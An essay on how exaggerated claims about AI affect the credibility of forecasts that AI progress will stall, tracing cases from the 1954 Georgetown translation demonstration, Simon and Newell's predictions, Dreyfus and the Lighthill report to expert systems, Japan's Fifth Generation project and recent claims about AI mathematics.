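# Overpromising About AI and the Credibility of Stall Forecasts

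## What missed promises have to do with forecasts of a stall

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of the AI company OpenAI, announced that its GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved mathematical problems, but solutions to all ten had already been published. Seven months later OpenAI announced that a newer model had disproved a geometry conjecture from 1946, and this time the company had outside mathematicians check the proof. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, an item taken from TechCrunch, mentioned the earlier mistake right after reporting the new result. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* called the announcement a potential milestone and "a test of the company's credibility".

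Exaggerated claims about AI are nearly as old as the field. A booster is a person or organisation that publicly promotes AI's prospects, out of conviction or self-interest. Boosters overpromise when their public claims about what AI does, or will do by some date, go beyond the evidence available at the time. A claim becomes a missed promise if the date passes, or someone runs the test, without the promised outcome. A stall forecast is a prediction that AI capabilities will soon stop improving or improve much more slowly. Journalists often call such a stall a plateau or a wall.

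Missed promises and stall forecasts often appear together, although a missed promise is about a company and a stall forecast is about the technology. A common explanation is the cry-wolf effect, in which people trust a claim or warning less after earlier ones proved false. In the fable, the wolf does come in the end. If the same happens with AI, people will dismiss a real change because they have heard of so many false ones.

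### How a promise could end in disbelief

In the cry-wolf account, a booster makes a promise about AI that is not met. Listeners then apply a credibility discount, the amount by which they lower their belief in the source's next claim because of its record. A critic who forecasts a stall gains credibility by comparison, without offering new evidence. When AI later makes real progress, the audience does not believe it.

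Boosters have reasons to promise a lot. The firms investing most in AI are often the ones announcing the shortest timelines, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and staff checked. The forecasts and the spending support each other, so neither independently confirms the other.

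The discount has a well-known precedent. According to Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, the American defence agency ARPA cut its funding when the thinking machines that researchers had promised in the late 1950s failed to appear, and the field lost its credibility and its ability to make further promises. An AI winter followed, a period of reduced funding and interest in AI after disappointed expectations. The phrase was in use by 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for a conference panel, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. In that scenario, which he thought unlikely, start-ups fail, the money disappears and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. His colleague Roger Schank was more worried. He thought large companies were filling AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and that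 when those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department, whatever the general public believed.

If he is right, the discount can also fall on researchers who promised nothing, because disappointed customers blame "AI" rather than a particular supplier. The effect on research also depends on who applies the discount. Newspaper readers who stop believing in AI have little effect, but funders who stop believing can slow the research and so help cause the stall that critics had forecast.

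Much of the historical evidence that distrust leads to stall forecasts is only that the two appeared at the same time. HackerNoon's *Long Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of press coverage, found that concern about a lack of progress peaked in 1988, and cites as an example an article from that May on the industry's failure to live up to its promises. But AI products were disappointing customers that year, so journalists could have worried about progress without distrusting anyone. A Scientific American column, *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, sets complaints about hype beside reports that core progress had stalled in some fields, such as information retrieval. More recently, MIT Technology Review recalled how boosters had posted charts and told everyone that progress was exponential, and then called 2025 "a year of reckoning".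 These examples show that writers pair the two themes, but not that a broken promise changed anyone's forecast.

As early as 1985, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned in *AI and the popular press* that the promises of people selling AI, together with misrepresentation in the press, might make real progress look insignificant beside what they had proclaimed. One later case seems to fit her warning. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, a rival company, released a proof that an AI model had found. Marcus's rebuke looks like disbelief caused by earlier overpromising, but people can also fail to expect a gain simply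 because such gains have been rare, even if missed promises haven't made them distrustful. Only days before the proof appeared, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for when anyone would settle the question was 2035, and Metaculus forecasters had no particular grievance against OpenAI.

### What counts as a miss

Boosters give dates, claim to have reached a goal, stage demonstrations and publish test scores. These do not fail in the same way.

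People can only say that a forecast missed its date if they agree on what event was predicted. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably in a laboratory, from when ordinary products use it and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Robotaxis drove in demonstrations long before they carried paying passengers, which happened years late. Wording also matters, because only a statement that something will happen by a given date can miss outright. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", while in 2025 his company predicted that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

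Forecasters who attach a probability to a date are even harder to prove wrong on a single question. Readers can instead check their calibration, the match between how confident a source sounds and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 70 per cent chance, about seven should happen, and the three misses don't count against the forecaster. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and the RAND review lists the lack of them among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

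Claims to have reached a loosely defined goal, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), are the hardest to assess. AGI broadly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and on its scale GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116.

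In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) judged a common claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against six positions on what AGI means. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance. It failed under three others, which look at a system's generality, its psychological profile or how efficiently it learns new skills. It could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that AI had replaced workers, and the sixth position rejects yes-or-no answers altogether. One person did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so another judge or a newer system might produce different verdicts. Even so, a claim to have reached AGI is a clear miss only if the claimant fixed a definition beforehand and the system then fell short of it. Without a fixed definition, the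 claim is too vague to score as a miss, though listeners may still feel cheated.

Such loose language is not necessarily meant to deceive. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes how words such as "reasoning" and "agent" have a rich everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. In the technical sense, a model "reasons" when it produces intermediate text before its answer. The public hears the everyday meaning, and a speaker who is challenged can fall back on the technical one. On the paper's account, this can happen because of mixed audiences and institutions that reward exciting language, even when nobody intends to deceive. The paper is a philosophical analysis of examples, so how far audiences are actually misled remains an open question.

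Someone who demonstrates an AI system implies that it can do the same thing again without hidden help. That promise is missed if outsiders cannot reproduce the performance under ordinary conditions, or if people were doing part of the work. Moltbook, a social network of more than a million AI agents, attracted wide attention early in 2026 until security researchers showed that humans were directing much of the activity. More often, and less seriously, a system did exactly what the audience saw but does it unreliably elsewhere. Whether that counts as a missed promise depends on how much reliability the presenter implied.

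A test score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. The score may be wrong, for instance because the model was trained on the test questions, in which case it will score lower on fresh questions of the same difficulty. People can also read too much into an accurate score. *Beyond the AI hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, repeats a point critics made when GPT-4 did well on the American bar exam, that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Saturation is a separate problem, in which models approach the maximum score and the benchmark stops distinguishing between them. Scores then flatten, which can look like a stall in AI even if models are still improving.

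### Late, stalled or impossible

A clearly missed promise might be evidence about the speaker's honesty or judgement, about how fast the technology is advancing, or about its eventual limit, but it is rarely equally good evidence about all of these.

A missed promise is most directly evidence about the person who made it, though dishonesty is only one possible explanation. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Anyone who repeated the programmers' estimate would have overpromised in good faith.

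A missed promise shows that the technology improved more slowly than promised, but it may still have improved quickly. METR also tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At a 50 per cent success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a booster promises forty hours, a working week, within a year. That increase requires about 5.3 doublings, which would take some 37 months at the measured pace. After a year, the horizon would be only a little over three hours. The promise would have failed badly even though the rate of improvement had not changed, so a critic would be wrong to take the failure as a sign that progress had stopped.

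When a promised advance arrives late, progress may still have been steady, whereas in a stall it stops or slows sharply for a time. A permanent limit is a much stronger claim, that a given method, or any method, will never achieve the advance. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. As Garvey notes, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, about forty years after the prediction. By 1968 it was reasonable to doubt the two men's sense of timing, but the missed deadline was no reason to think a machine could never do it.

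The comparison between booster and critic goes wrong in the same way when it treats "AGI by next year" and "no further progress" as the only choices, so that doubt about one becomes belief in the other. There are many possibilities between them, in which AI keeps improving but misses the ambitious dates, and much of the belief lost by the booster's forecast after a missed promise should shift to those. How much belief should shift, if any, depends on how surprising the miss was, which a simple probability model can make exact.

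### The critics' own case

Many people who forecast a stall have technical arguments that would stand even if no AI booster had ever missed a date. After the launch of GPT-5, Cal Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that companies had seen diminishing returns from enlarging their models and training them more. Companies then turned to post-training, which refines an already trained model for particular kinds of task, and he thought this brought narrower improvements than before. Other critics point to the limited supply of text, and one estimate in the RAND review is that language models will use up the available stock of high-quality public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, argues that models that work by predicting text lack an internal model of the world, sensory grounding and the capacity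 to plan. The strongest version of the argument is that such systems could not invent the designs that would replace them.

These arguments can be wrong, and some now look weak. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot sustain long reasoning on new problems, though it has little bearing on arguments about sensory grounding. The arguments also differ in what they predict. Newport's concerns one way of improving models, and early in 2025 the Centre for Future Generations answered arguments of that type by describing progress as a series of S-curves, in which gains from each method flatten and another method takes over. Its example was letting models deliberate longer before answering, which raised scores on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, from 2 to 25 per cent while the gains from larger training runs seemed to be slowing.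 This pattern is easier to identify in hindsight, since nothing guarantees that another method will follow, and the Centre itself allows that the newer methods may meet limits of their own.

Stall forecasts are also promises of a kind, and few come with a date. "Deep learning is hitting a wall", the title of a 2022 article by Marcus, gives no measure or deadline, so he can defend it as long as AI fails at something. By contrast, a forecast that METR's time horizon will take more than two years to double next time could turn out to be clearly wrong. Sarma and colleagues propose a broader test based on what happens when developers spend $10 billion or more on training a single model. Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising at that scale, but they disagree about whether the models will also get better at tasks unlike any they have seen.

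## The pioneers' predictions and how critics used them

The first AI researchers often put dates on their forecasts, which makes the forecasts fairly easy to score. Many of the failed forecasts followed a real success, in which a program solved a small problem that its designers had chosen. The designers, or the reporters watching, then assumed that the general problem would take only more of the same work.

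### A translator with 250 words

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. According to IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, a typist who knew no Russian entered more than sixty sentences, and the machine translated each in six or seven seconds. It had a dictionary of 250 Russian words and six rules for reordering, choosing, dropping and adding words. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, admitted that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation in important fields might well be "an accomplished fact". The next day, on the front page of the New York Times, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) reported that there was no foreseeable limit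 to the number of words the device could store.

The rules used numbered tags that the linguists attached to dictionary entries. The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, so they gave *gyeneral* the tag 21 and *mayor* the tag 110. When the program came to a 110, it checked for an earlier 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. This works for any pair of words that a linguist has foreseen, and in 1954 the linguists could foresee every pair because they wrote the sentences before assigning the tags. Hutchins lists 65 of the sentences in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, and 47 of them use one of four verbs: prepare, obtain, produce and determine.

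Dostert also told reporters, according to Hutchins, that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules, so each rule would have to cover far more words than before. A bigger dictionary makes this harder because it contains more words with several meanings, and the right meaning of one often depends on the meaning of another. Dostert hedged his forecast, but it was still an overpromise because a test on sentences his own team had prepared gave him no evidence about any other text.

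Ten years later, the government agencies funding such research wanted advice on it, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine could translate general scientific text without human help, and that none would soon. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team had still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than human ones. Readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

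ALPAC printed samples from four recent systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the old sentences read better. The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks this comparison was perhaps a major flaw, because the newer systems were translating unprepared text and the 1954 system could handle only its own restricted set of sentences. This is a fair defence of the newer systems, whose task was much harder. The difference also explains why the demonstration misled people, who used the quality of the prepared sentences to judge how well machines could translate the rest of the language.

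How far off Dostert's prediction was depends on what he meant by important fields. The Georgetown system was running at two laboratories by about 1963, four years after the latest date he predicted, though its output was poor. Readable translation of general text came with the neural translation systems of the mid-2010s, more than fifty years after that date.

Hutchins says ALPAC ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and convinced the public that machine translation was hopeless. The pioneers' lost credibility may have contributed, but the committee's case rested as much on a lack of demand. About 500 translators were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time one. Even a machine delivered on Dostert's schedule would have had to cost less than they did. Funding had also begun to shrink earlier, since the Georgetown project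 received none after 1963 and three other universities had ended their projects by 1964. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for basic research on language using computers, so his distrust did not extend to the whole field.

### Ten years, twenty years, a generation

The most famous forecasts of the period appear in Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the printed version of an address Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The forecasts covered ten years, so their deadline was November 1967. Simon and Newell had some grounds for confidence. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of formal logic, using rules of thumb to guide trial and error. But a later program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without rules of thumb, which suggests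 the theorems were an easier test than they looked.

The table gives the wording of their four predictions and of the other well-known promises from these years.

| Source | Promise | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", if the rules allow it | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
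| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Met by 2026 at the latest, almost 60 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Missed; no agreed test for a later date |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about such programs | 1967 | Still not met |
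| US Navy on the perceptron, New York Times, 8 July 1958 | A machine that will walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence | No date for the full list | Partly met, by much later machines |
| Simon, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, 1965 | Machines will be able, "within twenty years", to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Still not met |
| Minsky, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Mid-1990s | Missed; whether it has come true since depends on the definition |
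| Marvin Minsky, as quoted in Life, 20 November 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years" | 1973 to 1978 | Missed; Minsky disputed the quotation |

Scoring some of these predictions takes judgement. If proof alone counts, the theorem prediction arguably came true in 1996, when a program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question posed in the 1930s. If the machine must also find the mathematical idea, the prediction did not come true until the AI proofs of 2026. Early enthusiasts accepted much less. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for its proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, a proof he thought the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Pappus had published it around AD 300. Herbert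 Gelernter, who wrote the program, wrongly forecast in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

The perceptron was a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed with Navy money. At its 1958 demonstration, a computer simulating it learned, after about fifty attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. This was nowhere near consciousness, and people still quote the claim to mock it. Yet today's neural networks, which talk, write and recognise images, descend from the perceptron. Simon, Newell and Minsky all preferred programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, so the promise that looks silliest in the table came from the more fruitful line of research.

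Simon's twenty-year claim nearly repeated one he had made in 1960, that machines would be technically able to replace people in every organisational function in "much less than 25 years". Five years later, he kept 1985 as the latest date but dropped the "much less". The Life quotation is weaker evidence of Minsky's views, because a journalist, Brad Darrach, reported it and Minsky said that Darrach had misquoted him. The 1967 sentence, which Minsky published himself, is better evidence for judging his calibration.

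### What Dreyfus made of the failures

Among the critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most use of these predictions. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation had recruited him to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. In 1972 he expanded his 1965 paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. The 1965 paper contains two arguments that are easy to confuse.

One of Dreyfus's arguments is based on the field's record. He reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in each he found initial promise followed by difficulties and little further progress. He measured the failure against the researchers' own expectations and compared their idea of progress to that of a man who climbs a tree and thinks he is on his way to the moon. He inferred from the slowdown that AI was close to a boundary it could not cross with digital computers. This argument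 depends on the missed forecasts, or at least on the gap between what researchers expected and what they got.

Dreyfus's other argument did not depend on whether Simon had named a date. A chess player, he observed, does not examine every move. The player notices that a rook looks undefended and only then starts calculating, whereas a program has to work through the possibilities one by one, and there are soon too many to handle. Outside games, there may be no complete list of possibilities at all. Someone betting on a horse might need to know that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish checking every fact of that kind, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes do worse than a sensible person. Dreyfus found a similar problem in language, where the meaning of each word depends on the surrounding words, whose meanings are also unsettled.

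Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT and so a party to the dispute, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus had merged three claims: that AI has some limit in principle, that it had stagnated, and that the limit was near. Papert argued that knowing a limit exists doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know where it is. He added that people overlook relevant facts too, so the betting example does not show that machines must do worse than people. On stagnation, he said that Dreyfus had no measure of progress and relied mostly on early papers. He also objected that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking what a machine a million times larger might do.

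Dreyfus's claims about chess soon embarrassed him. He had written that no program could play "even amateur chess", and had enjoyed telling how a ten-year-old novice beat Newell and Simon's program in 1960. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He replied that he had stated a fact about the programs of 1965 and had made no prediction. His sentence was in the present tense, but he had also argued that because chess programs must discard some lines of play, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He conceded that for a finite game this was a practical objection rather than one of principle, but it proved wrong when Deep Blue eventually won by searching enormous numbers of positions, the method he had thought hopeless.

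Dreyfus's broader forecast has also fared badly. He held that significant progress on natural language would have to wait for a wholly different kind of computer, whose only known example was the brain. Language models now handle ambiguity and context on digital machines. His diagnosis of programs built from hand-written rules was better, since the systems that overcame these difficulties learned from examples. Dreyfus treated a real weakness in the methods of his day as a limit on computers in general, while the boosters had generalized too far from real success on small problems.

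### Combinatorial explosion and the Lighthill report

James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in a report published in 1973. Like Dreyfus, he both complained about promises and offered a technical diagnosis. He wrote that researchers had entered the field with high hopes that remained far from fulfilled, and that none of its discoveries had produced the promised impact. He named a general cause, combinatorial explosion, which is the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger.

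Board games show how severe this is. Papert took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 in draughts. A program that looks *n* moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, must consider 30ⁿ sequences in chess and 7ⁿ in draughts. At six moves that is 729 million against about 118,000, so a method that handles draughts easily needs about 6,000 times as much work in chess. Looking two moves further in chess multiplies the work by another 900. A designer who starts with a small problem therefore can't tell from it how much work a large one will take.

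The same arithmetic shows that the objection does not set a permanent limit. Searching one move further takes 30 times as much work, which about five doublings of computing speed would offset. If speed doubles every two years, exhaustive search gains roughly one move a decade, and methods that skip branches which cannot change the result gain more. A forecaster who had done this calculation in 1957 would have expected machines to improve steadily at chess but miss Simon's date by a long way. The calculation is impossible for problems without a fixed list of moves, so for those problems the objection supports doubt about any predicted date and about any claim that the goal is unreachable.

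In the 1970s AI researchers applied the new mathematical theory of computational complexity to their field and found that many of its central problems were NP-complete or harder. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems that is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. This was another good reason to expect slow progress, and it didn't depend on anyone's record of promises.

In his report, Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed the ambitious research meant to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an article by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, draws on work by Jon Agar to explain why this research was so vulnerable to criticism. Researchers had blurred the line between particular techniques and general intelligence, which let them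 make vast promises from narrow results but also let a critic attack the link between the two. Haigh also writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. If so, the funders already distrusted the work and favoured cutting it, and the missed promises gave them an argument for doing so.

### The winter that may not have happened

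In the usual story, the broken promises and Lighthill's report brought on a first AI winter, lasting from about 1974 to 1980. Haigh tested this against the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership grew by roughly 23 per cent a year in what should have been the worst years for AI, compared with about 19 per cent a year in the four years before. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, so a general boom in computing does not explain the rise.

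His other evidence supports the same conclusion. In Google's collection of scanned books, use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" stopped growing for a time in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age, and then rose steadily through the 1970s. The field's international conference, which grew out of a 1956 workshop with ten pioneers, had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977. American researchers founded a national association for AI in 1979.

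None of these figures measures funding. Joining a special interest group costs little, and a field can attract students while its best laboratories lose their grants. Haigh acknowledges this. ARPA had given large sums to a few institutions, such as MIT and Stanford, without formal competition, and any cut would have hurt them most. Their researchers and graduates were also the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so readers and audiences could easily have mistaken a bad decade at a few laboratories for the history of the whole field.

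Even at those laboratories, the cuts may have had a cause other than disappointment with AI. In 1973 Congress, worried since the Vietnam War about military influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Garvey argues that ARPA cut its support because the promised thinking machines had not appeared, but this restriction could explain the cuts without any loss of trust in AI. Comparing ARPA's cuts to AI with its cuts to other university research would help distinguish the two explanations. If AI lost no more than other fields, broken promises probably contributed little.

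The cry-wolf account only partly fits this period. Machine translation and Michie's laboratory each depended on a few funders, who could point to disappointing results when they withdrew support. But a much larger group of people, those choosing what to study or which society to join, kept entering the field even though they had heard the same promises and seen them fail. Haigh reserves the name "AI winter" for the late 1980s, when a far larger commercial boom collapsed.

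## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Simon and Dostert had based their predicted dates on their own programs. During the commercial boom of the 1980s, most such dates came from governments and companies that feared a rival would succeed first. Planners needed goals large enough to justify a ten-year budget, so they promised machines that depended on discoveries nobody had yet made.

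### Programs made of rules

The product behind the boom was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules from human specialists to a narrow field. A simplified one for checking computer orders might contain two rules:

- If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
- If the controllers need more slots than the cabinet has, add a second cabinet.

A separate program, the inference engine, looks for a rule whose condition is true, carries out its instruction and then looks again, because each change may make another rule apply. If an order includes a drive and the cabinet is already full, the engine adds a controller under the first rule. That makes the second rule's condition true, so the engine adds a cabinet. This process is called forward chaining. A diagnostic program can instead chain backwards, starting from a suspected disease and looking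 for the findings that would confirm it.

The engine contains nothing about disks or diseases, so it can run other rules. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford took the medical rules out of Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and kept the rest as an empty "shell". To fill a shell, "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, drafted rules, ran test cases and traced each mistake to the rules that caused it. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum claimed, and still claims, that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

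If the manufacturer then brings out a drive with a built-in controller, the program will add a needless controller to every order until someone notices, rewrites the first rule and checks that the second still works. The program contains no information about what a controller is for, so it cannot detect the mistake. Critics called such programs brittle because a small change in the world could make them useless.

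XCON, the best-known success, did this kind of work for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who feared an AI winter) designed it to check customers' orders and work out where each component should go. DEC's staff had done this by hand, and many attempts to automate it had failed. Polit, a DEC employee, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that the first version reached DEC in 1980 with about 750 rules. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the saving at $25 million a year, and DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million with XCON and a related system.

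Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of XCON's product knowledge changed every year, and puts its eventual size at up to 6,000 rules. If the rules changed at the same rate, the staff had to revise between 2,400 and 3,000 a year, or roughly ten every working day. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost less than $12 million a year, so if DEC's figures were anywhere near right, XCON paid for itself. But DEC could spread the cost over a huge number of orders, and few other companies had a task like that.

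Expert systems were a disappointment in medicine, even though diagnosis had looked like an ideal use for them. Diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, as Senator (2026) points out in *Implications for AI Research*, so even a program that did it well saved doctors little work. In 1984 the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in medicine, law, finance and other professions. John Horgan recalls in Scientific American that when he asked about the forecast in 1998, Hayes-Roth conceded that AI had fallen short and explained that a program built for one specialised task could not easily be adapted to another.

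### Japan's ten-year plan

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a project to build a "fifth generation" of computers for the 1990s. The machines were meant to converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, draw inferences and make decisions. The government planned to spend about $450 million over ten years and expected industry to contribute at least as much. A new institute, ICOT, opened in Tokyo in April 1982 with some 40 researchers, nearly all on loan from computer companies and national laboratories. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted that they all be under 35.

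One aim of the Fifth Generation project was national prestige. Shapiro (1992) quoted a report he had written ten years earlier, which described the project as meant to refute the accusation that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad.

ICOT based its designs on logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. In most other programming languages, the programmer has to spell out the steps. For example, given that Aiko is Ben's parent, that Ben is Chika's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Aiko is Chika's grandparent without a written procedure for finding grandparents. Larger problems involve many possible chains of inference, so ICOT also designed parallel hardware, in which many processors follow different chains at the same time.

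ICOT built most of what it had planned in this area. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, a programming language called KL1, an operating system, a theorem prover and a trial system for legal reasoning. The machines ran several dozen to hundreds of times faster than a single processor on suitable problems. One evaluator in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* credited them with 100 million logical inferences a second and ranked the work among the best in the world.

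But none of this amounted to a computer that could converse, learn or understand pictures. Computer specialists told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the project had veered away from AI towards parallel processing and logic programming, although an American scientist who saw the results thought it was "pretty much on track". When the ten years ended, the New York Times reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had failed to produce technology that Japanese industry wanted. The story, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, puts the cost at $400 million, while Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives about $417 million. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Fuchi remarked that critics who had once called the project reckless now complained that it had not achieved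 "such grand goals".

John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language Lisp, had predicted both results in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He called parallel logic machines a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that ICOT would build them. He was much less hopeful about the grander goals, which were badly defined and, in the case of common sense, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". McCarthy made his predictions by separating the parts of the plan that engineers knew how to do from the parts they didn't, without a record of missed Japanese deadlines to go on.

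### How the plan became a race

The book that McCarthy was reviewing did more than ICOT's own announcements to alarm Americans. Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* in 1983 and adapted it for a computer magazine the next year. In the magazine version, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), they wrote that Japan's survival as a nation was at stake and that Americans could choose when to join in but not whether. They urged the United States to start at once. In the book, they said that the United States was two or three years ahead, but "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day".

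*The great race*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, repeated the warning and asked whether the Japanese could produce the machines first, which presupposes that somebody would produce them. Readers worried about who would win had little reason to question the weakest part of the claim, that the machines were possible within ten years.

Feigenbaum had a commercial interest in the answer. He had co-founded two AI companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, and aimed to scare his readers into action, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s. He may well have believed what he wrote. McCarthy complained of "apocalyptic language" among Western computer scientists, who wrote as if only one country's computer industry could survive. But he credited the book with caution about what kind of American project to set up. He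 thought the government should not copy the Apollo moon programme, because it had needed no new scientific discoveries and its managers could plan it to the end.

The American government announced a large programme anyway. In 1983 DARPA, formerly ARPA, committed $1 billion over ten years to Strategic Computing. It promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots and the Navy a battle management system. Haigh writes that the plan assumed existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would scale up once computers became faster. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) later drew the same contrast with Apollo that McCarthy had, because the programme's goals required fundamental advances. American companies also formed a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Ten years after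 the Lighthill report, Britain started the Alvey programme, in which government and industry jointly paid for work on knowledge-based systems, chips, software engineering and speech.

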